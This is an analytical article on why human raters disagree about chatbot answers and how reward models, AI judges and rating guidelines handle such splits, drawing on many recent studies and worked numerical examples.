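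Disagreements about safety often arise because raters aren't told whether to put helpfulness or caution first, so the result depends on the panel's own values. The developer can settle which answer is correct in these cases by deciding what its chatbot should refuse.

Style is the largest class of disagreement and the hardest to interpret. In one example, someone asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual taste rather than error. If some people reliably prefer long answers and others short ones, the result depends on who is on the panel. But the labels describe how the two answers differ and don't explain why each person chose one. People who hardly care about length might be choosing almost at random. *Beyond Consensus* makes a similar distinction between systematic variation,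 which a model can learn, and random variation, which it can't. MultiPref could help separate the two because each rater judged about 225 examples. Researchers could check whether raters who favored longer answers in one half of their examples also tended to do so in the other half.

Most of these raters were crowdworkers rather than professionals judging answers in their own field, so the shares may be quite different for doctors or lawyers. GDPval suggests that experts care about presentation too, but they are also more likely than crowdworkers to catch errors.

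### Changing who rates

Earlier research mostly compared the labels given by raters of different backgrounds. DICES, a 2023 dataset, for example, showed that raters' demographics predicted disagreement about whether chatbot conversations were safe. Such findings don't establish whether the differences persist in a model trained on thousands of labels at once.

In more recent experiments, researchers train models on ratings from different groups and compare the results. Chua and colleagues cite one such study, Ali and colleagues' *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (2026), which found that the demographic make-up of the raters can change how the trained model behaves. The way developers handle disagreement, the rating scale and the training method can also change the model's behavior.

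The make-up of the rater pool and the way disagreement is handled can also amplify each other's effects. Suppose 65% of family doctors and 35% of emergency physicians would choose the reassuring answer for the tired user. If a developer draws five family doctors at random and records the majority's choice, the reassuring answer wins about 76% of the time. With five emergency physicians, it wins about 24% of the time. Majority voting widens the 30-point difference between the professions to about 53 points, while soft labels would keep it at 30 points on average.

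A comparison like this needs a control, because two models trained on ratings from random halves of the same pool will also differ somewhat. The make-up of the pool matters only if models trained on different groups differ by more than that. To test this with experts, a developer could have many family doctors and many emergency physicians rate the same answers, then train one chatbot on each group's ratings. If the two chatbots' advice to tired users differed by more than the control models' advice did, the developer would know that its choice of raters had affected the advice.

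## Which disagreements disappear with repetition, discussion or clearer rules

A developer whose raters disagree can have them judge the same answers again, let them talk to one another, or rewrite the guidelines. Each step is also a test, because the three views of disagreement predict different results:

| | If the split is noise | If there is no single answer | If it depends on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
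| The same rater judges again | Often changes verdict | May pick at random or follow a habit | Usually gives the same verdict |
| Raters discuss the item | Agree once someone points out the mistake, even if the majority made it | Agree only if someone gives way or they settle on a convention | Stay divided, or agree on whatever most of this panel already thought |
| Developers clarify the rules | Little change if raters understood the old rules and slipped | Agree, because the new rule makes the choice | Agree if they put the rule before their own values |

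Systematic mistakes are hard to catch with any of these tests. A physician who learned something false in medical school will give the same answer again and defend it, much as a physician with unusual values would.

### Asking the same rater twice

Suppose a rater chooses answer A with probability q each time they see an item. Two separate judgments will then match with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

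If a physician answers the same two-option question twice, with an independent 70% chance of being right each time, the two answers will match 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). If random slips are the only cause of disagreement and everyone is equally prone to them, two physicians will agree with each other as often as one physician agrees with themselves. If raters agree with themselves more often than with one another, they differ in some lasting way. But people can also agree with themselves because they remember their first answer, so researchers need to leave a gap between the two judgments.

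*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so 74% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight, though with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

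These participants were the users, so they didn't have to guess who was asking or what that person wanted. They still failed to repeat nearly a third of their preferences. Two people with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would disagree nearly a third of the time.

Raters were much steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point, though that is a fairly generous margin on a five-point scale. Different raters agreed only modestly, with an alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. This is roughly what the panel view predicts, but differences in severity, where some raters consistently score lower than others, could also reduce alpha.

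### Raters with no preference

Some raters may answer inconsistently because they have no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question at different times, their answers were often only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and answered only because someone had asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data contain them too. They also describe constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. Unlike non-attitudes, these carry some information about what the rater cares about.

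Their evidence comes partly from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

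We can't tell from those 25 cases how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at people who had already contradicted themselves. They also inferred the cause from the content, assuming that nobody has a stable view about a greeting. But PRISM's participants scored several chatbots' opening replies side by side, and the same greeting might reasonably score lower next to a better one.

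One reply may be better even when a rater has a non-attitude, meaning no real opinion about which to prefer. For example, a physician who has never thought about how to break bad news may choose between two replies at random.

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (2026), whose US raters judged how harmful users' requests were, rather than how good an AI system's answers were.

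The researchers calculated this figure without repeated ratings. They grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm, measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. They took a ratio near one as a sign of weak or missing preferences.

Suppose one rater scores five requests about drugs by how dangerous each is, giving them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another gives all five a 90. If their scores vary equally on other subjects, the first rater counts as less consistent under this measure, but may just be drawing finer distinctions.

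To test how filtering raters affects the results, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It isn't clear how these counts produce the 18.6% figure. Removing half of the raters at random would probably also reverse some close votes. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so removing them also makes the panel stricter. The reversals are therefore at least partly due to who is on the panel.

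A separate analysis in the same paper is more convincing. It used three pairs of requests that, in one researcher's judgment, asked for the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average score for this pair was also 15 points lower under the second wording, and random slips wouldn't shift a whole group's scores in one direction.

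### Changes during a session

A rater's judgment may also drift with fatigue or distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend hours labeling disturbing material may begin to prefer different answers, perhaps warmer or more validating ones. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measured effect.

They argue that adding raters wouldn't necessarily cancel the drift. Suppose physicians choose the reassuring answer for the tired user 40% of the time when fresh and 60% of the time after a long shift. If half of the labels come from each state, a reward model learns to score the two answers equally. Adding physicians who work the same shifts gives a more precise estimate of the same 50% average.

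The best-known evidence of such drift among legal decision-makers is disputed. Shai Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests right after a break and almost none just before the next one. Critics answered that cases weren't heard in random order, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session. A developer can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which raters see an item early in the session and which see it late.

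### What discussion settles

Discussion can correct mistakes that a rater would repeat when working alone. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause and colleagues, 2018), retinal specialists discussed photographs of eyes until they agreed on how advanced a patient's disease was. The researchers compared that consensus with majority votes. Where the two differed, the reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, in 36% of cases and an artifact in the image in another 20%. These disagreements fit the noise view because anyone can check them by looking at the photograph again.

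Even one well-defined medical task can produce several kinds of disagreement, some of which survive discussion. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann et al., 2019) studied 36 experts who labeled stages of sleep from recordings of brain activity and other signals, across 4,543 cases. The experts' backgrounds, the quality of the data and the clarity of the guidelines all helped predict who would disagree at first and which disagreements would survive discussion, though in different ways.

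An earlier study by the same group, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), gave online workers one fairly objective task and one subjective task. Whether they could resolve a disagreement depended on how divided they were at first, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed it. So if raters still disagree after exchanging two hurried messages, a developer can't conclude that their disagreement is irresolvable. The three psychiatrists who scored mental health answers talked only before they began scoring, and never discussed the answers on which they later disagreed.

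Agreement after discussion may also be conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, although people who judged alone almost never made that mistake. Conformity fell sharply when participants could write their answers privately. Raters may also give way because a colleague on the panel is senior or because they want to finish.

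A second private vote after the discussion removes some of this pressure. It also helps to check which side changed its votes. If discussion only wears down the minority, the panel will nearly always settle on the first majority's answer, and counting the original votes would have taken less work. The eye specialists sometimes overturned a majority, so their discussions did more than wear down the minority.

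A better check is to have two separate panels discuss the same item. Suppose 60% of physicians favor answer A, and every panel of five talks until it unanimously adopts the view of its initial majority. Each panel has a 68% chance of choosing A, so two panels will reach opposite unanimous verdicts about 43% of the time. Anyone who saw only one panel would think the physicians had found the answer. If separate panels usually reach the same verdict when their members start out evenly divided, conformity is a less likely explanation, though both panels could still share a misconception.

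### Asking for an opinion or imposing a standard

Before clarifying the rules, a developer has to decide whether raters should apply a rule at all. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguished two kinds of instructions that researchers had often mixed together. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own opinions, so the labels resemble survey responses. Prescriptive instructions tell raters to apply one standard, even if they disagree with it.

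Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Two people in that group agreed 73.9% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and its members agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and its members agreed 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15.

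The short definition had no measurable effect. Raters who were given it also disagreed about much the same posts as the people giving personal opinions, which suggests that they relied on their own views. Physicians could do the same if their guidelines say only that an answer should be accurate and supportive.

Two raters who are asked for their own opinions may disagree and both have answered correctly. If they are asked to apply a prescriptive rule instead, disagreement means that at least one of them misapplied the rule or that the rule is incomplete. When the instructions don't make clear which task raters have, nobody can tell whether a split vote reflects a difference of opinion or a problem with the rule or how it was applied.

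### Measuring the room that rules leave

To find where guidelines leave a choice, Buyl and colleagues check each pair of answers against every principle separately. For each principle, a judge says which answer follows it better, or that neither does. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other. When someone needs an emergency number, several principles favor "911" over "You should call the emergency telephone number."
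- **Conflict:** principles favor different answers. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" does better at referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

Raters have discretion in the last two cases but not under consensus, so the paper calls a choice against the consensus arbitrary. When principles conflict, it records which one the rater's choice favors and uses a formula like the Bradley–Terry model to give each principle a priority score.

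They applied this to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, and to PKU-SafeRLHF. The 21 principles came from a project that asked members of the public for rules for a chatbot. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Where the principles agreed, the human label went against them 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

The 28.9% is not an error rate. The people who labeled the Anthropic data had never seen these principles, and its developers had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was harmful. GPT-4o decided which answer each principle supported, and it may have been wrong. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 support neither answer. The metric would be more informative if raters had the principles in front of them and people checked GPT-4o's judgments.

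The priority scores are easier to interpret. When principles conflicted in the Anthropic data, the human labels were most often consistent with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least often with being helpful or obedient or protecting free speech. No principle took priority in every conflict. Reward models fine-tuned on these labels learned a similar order, ranking 14% to 21% of pairs of principles the opposite way from the human labels. For two chatbots trained with such reward models, the figures were 44% and 71%, no better than before the training. So even when human discretion follows a pattern that a reward model can learn, a chatbot trained with that reward model may not learn it.

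Developers can't remove all discretion by writing more principles. A new principle settles some cases that the old principles left open, but it will probably conflict with an old principle in others. Narrowing a principle reduces conflict but leaves more cases uncovered.

### Rewriting a rule and telling judges how to read it

Courts and legislatures deal with unclear laws by amending the text and by adopting conventions for reading it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tried both on AI models that judge whether a chatbot's answer complies with a rule. They started with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its chatbot, Claude, and tested them on real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one of five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

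In one experiment, all five models were told to use the same strategy for reading a rule, to limit how differently they could interpret it. The twelve strategies were adapted from legal practice and included a narrow one that stays close to the rule's wording and a broad one that considers its purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no strategy. But no strategy worked equally well for every rule.

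To rewrite rules, they had one model apply all twelve strategies, which gave them twelve interpreters. A second model proposed new wordings and kept those that made the interpreters agree. One version of the method also penalized large changes to the text. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. An eleven-to-one split gives about 0.41. The average over 5,000 conversations fell for all five rules they rewrote:

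| What the answer had to do | What the rewritten rule requires | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
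| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first row suggests how this happened. Interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether a soup recipe complied with the original rule, because a recipe doesn't oppose torture. It clearly complies with the new rule, because it doesn't condone torture either. The rewrite ended the dispute by replacing a duty to speak against cruelty with a duty not to support it. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial shift in meaning, but a chatbot that says nothing when a user describes something cruel would violate the original duty and comply with the new one.

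He et al. acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author wanted. The interpreters were AI models, and twelve versions of one model may agree more readily than twelve lawyers would.

### Adding rules changes how judges apply the old ones

A developer who settles disputes by adding rules will end up with a long list. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested how a long list affects AI judges, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Six models judged 500 conversations against each rule alone and against the whole list.

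In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot said that melatonin was generally considered safe and that it would probably try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it checked only that rule, but found no violations when it was given all 57 rules at once.

Depending on the model, between 37 and 45 of the 57 rules had a significantly different violation rate when judged as part of the list rather than separately. Nearly all the changes were toward leniency, including for some of the rules OpenAI ranks highest. Liao and colleagues call a model inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the whole list doesn't match its separate verdicts on the rules. Models were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules and 40% to 80% when it had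 all 57.

Some of that growth may come from false flags accumulating as rules are added. Suppose a model checks each rule separately and wrongly flags a harmless answer 1% of the time per rule. If these errors are independent, it will wrongly flag the answer at least once 2% of the time with two rules and 44% of the time with 57. The separate checks would then be too strict, and the verdict on the whole list might be right, but this can't be settled because the rules have no answer key.

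It can also be sensible to read a rule in light of the rules around it, as courts do with statutes. In another example from Liao and colleagues, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" was in a car with a much drunker driver, and the chatbot urged the user to drive instead. A model labeled this a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illegal behavior, but described it as encouraging safety when given the whole list. Lawyers might disagree about this case too, but a court would have to explain which consideration prevailed and why.

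Telling the models to go through the list rule by rule made three of them more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better, reducing one model's inconsistency from 71% to 38% of conversations. The researchers trained the model to make its verdicts on the whole list match its verdicts on each rule separately, and they note that the reverse would have been equally valid. Training in either direction would make the model more consistent, but the choice determines whether it adopts its stricter or more lenient verdicts.

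Rewriting the list also helped. Two revised versions made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent, while making 4% inconsistent. Both added instructions on which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. These results come from AI models, and physicians might handle a long list differently. But a developer who adds a rule to settle one disagreement should check whether raters still apply the old rules the same way.

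### Agreement that the rule created

Telling raters to choose the shorter response would end almost all disagreement, but their agreement wouldn't show that it's easy to tell which response is better, or that there is a correct answer.

A sensible rule can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose the developer tells the five physicians that an answer to the tired user must mention every serious cause, and all five now choose the alarming answer. A follower of Hart would say the developer has made a choice the old guidelines left open. A follower of Dworkin could say the old guidelines already required that answer, or that they required the reassuring one and the new rule is a mistake. All of them would expect the physicians to agree under the new rule.

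In some conversations, the same AI model reached one verdict when told to read a rule narrowly and the opposite verdict when told to read it broadly. A developer could get more agreement by telling every judge to use the same strategy, but the verdicts in those conversations would then depend on which strategy the developer picked.

One way to learn more is to have two people who understand the guidelines' purpose rewrite them separately. If raters reach the same verdict under both versions, that verdict probably follows from the original purpose, unless the two writers share a bias. If raters agree with each other under each version but the two versions lead to opposite verdicts, the disagreement has only moved from the raters to the writers.

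Disagreement is easier to interpret when raters have been given a clear rule. In the hate speech experiment, pairs of raters with detailed guidelines still disagreed about 6% of the time. When the guidelines plainly covered the tweet, one of the two had applied them wrongly. Disagreement between raters who were asked for their personal opinions didn't show that either had made a mistake.

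## What a reward model learns from a divided panel

Showing raters an item again or having them discuss it can reveal why they disagree. A typical reward model receives little of that evidence because it learns only from which response raters preferred in each pair.

### One score gap, two kinds of panel

Suppose 60% of physicians' votes on the tired user's question go to the alarming answer A and 40% to the reassuring answer B. A Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best when the gap between the two scores is

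$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

The gap of 0.405 is equally consistent with every physician choosing A 60% of the time and with 60% of physicians always choosing A while 40% always choose B. Asking more physicians to vote once each makes the estimate more precise but doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

A developer therefore can't tell from the gap whether the split is noise, indeterminacy or a matter of who is on the panel. Wavering physicians may be making random mistakes about a question with a correct answer, or picking arbitrarily because there is no single correct answer. Two camps may have different priorities, or one camp may share a misconception. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, including the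 rater's identity and momentary lapses.

Two different physicians agree 52% of the time whether individual physicians waver between verdicts or the panel is divided into camps with fixed views. Having the same physician rate the same case again can distinguish these situations, because a physician who wavers repeats their verdict only 52% of the time, while a member of a camp always does.

Rater identities can also distinguish wavering physicians from fixed camps, without repeat ratings, if the same physicians judge many items that split them 60–40. Any two waverers would agree on about 52% of the items. With camps, two physicians from the same camp would agree on every item, and two from opposite camps would agree on none. Neither repeat ratings nor rater identities show whether there is a correct answer.

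Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers, once by scoring each answer separately and, at another time, by comparing the two directly. A student's two verdicts (A, B or no preference) matched 60% of the time. When two students compared the same pair, their verdicts matched 59% of the time, so students agreed with themselves hardly more often than with one another. The disagreement looks more like inconsistency within individual students than a split between groups with settled preferences, but the change of format may also have changed what the students were judging, which is how Dsouza and Kovatchev interpret the result.

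If nobody records who the raters were, vote shares can't even show how many raters like an answer best. Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C, and split evenly on every pair. Half of them may rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favorite. Or they may be spread equally over all six possible rankings, so B is the favorite of a third of them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of raters can produce the same vote shares.

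### How a majority's favorite can come second

With three or more answers, pooling the votes can also change which answer wins. Let C be the reassuring answer B without the advice to see a doctor if the trouble lasts. Suppose a share s of physicians wants the warning and ranks the answers A, B, C. The rest think alarm does the most harm and rank them B, C, A.

If s is more than one half, a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. But suppose a developer collects votes on all three pairs equally often and fits a Bradley–Terry model. A wins a share s of its comparisons. B wins a share 1 − s against A and every comparison with C, an average of 1 − s/2. The model gives A the highest score only if

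$$s > 1 - \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s > \frac{2}{3}$$

When s is 60%, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 points above A, and C about 1.24 points below A:

| Comparison | Physicians' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that most physicians prefer B to A, which is false. If the developer removed C from the data, A would score 0.405 points higher than B. So B scores higher than A only because the developer included C, which every physician considers worse than B.

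Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. This term from voting theory here means the average share of votes an answer wins against the alternatives.

The proof rests on a property of the best fit. Training stops improving when, for every answer a,

$$\sum_{c \ne a} \hat{p}(a, c) = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a, c)$$

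where p(a, c) is the actual share of votes for a over another answer c, and p̂(a, c) is the share the model predicts. The model therefore predicts the right total of wins for each answer, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, because it does better against every third answer and is predicted to win the direct comparison. The order of the scores must then match the order of the actual totals.

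The theorem assumes that every pair appears equally often and that the model can give each answer any score. Real reward models score new answers by their resemblance to old ones, so they follow the rule only approximately. An election also has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce endless different answers. The Borda counts therefore depend on which answers the developer chooses to compare.

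According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a known failure of Borda counting is that it can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. In the physicians' case, though, nobody ranks B last, whereas 40% rank A last, so a developer who wanted a compromise between two legitimate sets of priorities might be happy with B. The physicians who favor A might not be, and they could put A first by pretending to rank B last.

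The problem disappears if raters disagree only because of random errors that affect every answer in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted model then ranks answers by their average value to raters. So the standard model works as intended when raters are all trying to judge the same thing and err at random, but it becomes unreliable when they want different things.

Votes also don't record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot, most of whose customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers each lose one unit of value from reading about it, and the other 20% each gain twenty. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units per customer on average, but 80% of customers would vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method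 that learns only from comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

### What the alternatives assume

Developers have several ways to record or model a split, and each depends on an assumption about what the split means:

| Method | What it takes from a three-to-two vote for A | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A is better | The majority is right or has the authority to decide |
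| Soft label | 60% chose A | The model should predict the share of votes |
| Margin term | A is better, but needs only a small lead | The majority picks the winner, and the split shows how strong the preference is |
| Mean and variance | Each answer's average value, and how much that value varies | The values raters place on an answer follow a bell curve |
| Distribution over quality levels | The chance of each rating for each answer | A rating means the same thing for every answer |
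| Separate models | Scores for each rater or group | Raters or groups have preferences that carry over to new items |

Majority labels and soft labels can produce different winners. In the example, if s is above one half and large panels vote on each pair, the majority labels are A over B, A over C and B over C, so a model trained on them ranks A first. A model trained on soft labels ranks B first until s reaches two thirds, so soft labels aren't neutral either.

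A margin term keeps a single winner for each pair and adjusts how far its score should lead. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, train the model to minimize

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} - m)}\right)$$

where m is 1 if the votes are unanimous, 0.2 if they split six to four, and 0 if they split evenly. A disputed pair still pushes the scores apart. When the two scores are equal, an evenly split pair pushes about two thirds as hard as a unanimous one.

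Collecting ten human votes per pair would have been expensive, so Padmakumar and colleagues used a language model to generate the votes. The original human label still determined the winner, and the formula for m measures only how lopsided the votes are. So if all ten votes had gone to the other answer, the human's choice would have received the largest possible margin.

The method was tested on 150 pairs, for which three people estimated how ten users would vote. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The model got better at matching the spread of views, but the test was small enough that this gain could be due to chance.

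Separate models can preserve the different views of groups of raters, as the jury-learning system does by predicting each rater's vote. Halpern and colleagues object that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups may not provide enough data. Published results for models that adapt to individual users also warrant caution. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite an improvement of 10% to 25% from one such method, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its developers simulated the users' disagreements.

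Halpern and colleagues train several reward models whose combined votes match the raters' vote shares, which doesn't require knowing the raters' identities. For a 60–40 split, models with 60% of the weight should score A higher and the rest should score B higher. The number of models doesn't have to grow with the number of raters. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen raters, the copies' vote shares would have an average squared error of at most 0.01, however large the population. However, the models need not correspond to actual groups of raters.

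### Why choices alone can't reveal variance

A model that predicts a mean and a variance seems well suited to disputed items. It treats an answer's value to a randomly chosen rater as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the values of two answers are independent, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

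where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A 60% vote for A requires the fraction in the brackets to be about 0.25. The average difference in value could be 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Raters would be nearly indifferent in one case and bitterly divided in the other. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten never changes any predicted vote, so votes can't determine the size of the variance.

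The problem is worse in the many datasets that contain only two answers per prompt. A single vote share can't determine two means and two standard deviations, so the model has to infer from other prompts which answer is more divisive.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve the problem by adding two labels, called anchors, to individual answers. Each anchor records whether an answer reaches a fixed level of quality. Suppose raters say whether answers deserve at least 4 out of 10 ("acceptable") and at least 7 ("good"):

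| | At least 4 | At least 7 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 84% | 16% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Answer B | 69% | 31% | 5.5 | 3 |

In a direct comparison, raters would split evenly between A and B, but the anchors show that B is much more divisive. To calculate how much raters differ on an answer, let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the share of raters who think the answer reaches the lower and the higher level, respectively. The standard deviation is the distance between the levels divided by z₁ − z₂, and the mean is the lower level plus z₁ standard deviations. For A, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the standard deviation is 3/2 = 1.5 and the mean is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5.

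Using anchors works if every rater means the same thing by "good." A harsh rater who seldom calls any answer good would make answers look more divisive than they are, so anchors bring back the differences in harshness that comparing two answers removes.

Fang and colleagues took their anchors from automated scores instead of human raters. They scored each answer with an existing reward model or an AI judge and set the two levels at fixed points in the distribution of those scores. Such labels can fix the model's scale, but they contain no information about how much people disagree over a particular answer.

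Raters can also supply a scale by saying how strongly they prefer an answer. Zhang and colleagues train their mean-and-variance model to treat a difference in value of less than half a point as a tie, up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The two explanations of the 60% vote then predict different shares of ties. If the average difference is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 1, about 37% of raters should call the pair a tie, compared with only about 4% if the average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 10.

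### Picking the winner or matching the spread

In theory, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote should give disputed pairs a smaller score gap than pairs on which raters agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on new pairs from the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets and found little sign of it. For MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning on pairs where raters agreed and 80% where they diverged. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, so the model became less confident on both kinds of pairs without learning which were disputed.

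They then compared models on two tasks. Accuracy is how often the model's preferred answer matched an individual rater's choice. The detection score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than another pair, so guessing would score 0.50:

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
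| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The best models improved at finding disputed pairs while staying about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model. This is progress on representing the spread of views, though a model with a detection score of 0.65 would still miss many disputes. The mean-and-variance model trained only on winners, using the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, did much worse than the one trained on how strong each preference was. This fits the argument that winners alone provide too little information about variance, although the two models also differed in other ways.

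Fang and colleagues mainly report gains in accuracy. They trained models on four datasets with split votes and tested them on RewardBench, which marks one answer in each pair as better. With MultiPref data and a small Llama model, a Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7% with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels, while a mean-and-variance model without anchors scored 73.2%. Adding anchors raised the mean-and-variance model's accuracy to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on which AI system supplied them. With HelpSteer3 data, soft labels did better than majority labels. The best model without anchors scored 79.4%, and models with anchors scored 79.9% to 83.8%.

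RewardBench assumes there is a correct answer, so these results don't show that the model learned how much people disagree. The anchors also gave the model extra judgments from capable AI systems, which the models it was compared with did not receive. Some of the improvement may come from that information about quality rather than from a better estimate of variance.

The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts the probability that an answer deserves each rating from 1 to 9. It could in principle represent two camps of raters by putting half the probability near 2 and half near 8, which a single bell curve can't do. But the researchers trained it on pairs of answers, pushing its ratings toward 9 for the chosen answer and toward 1 for the rejected one. Any remaining spread may reflect the model's difficulty in predicting which answer was chosen rather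 than disagreement among raters.

On the same base model, the new method was 1.1 to 2.1 points more accurate than Bradley–Terry training. The larger headline gain of 2.9 to 7.4 points comes from comparing it with earlier reward models built on other systems. In a separate test on role-play conversations, a Bradley–Terry model scored 63.5% overall, the same model with a margin term scored 64.2%, and the new model scored 64.3%. Labeling some answers as good, normal or bad raised the new model's score to 65.4%. All of these gains are in how often the model chooses the right answer.

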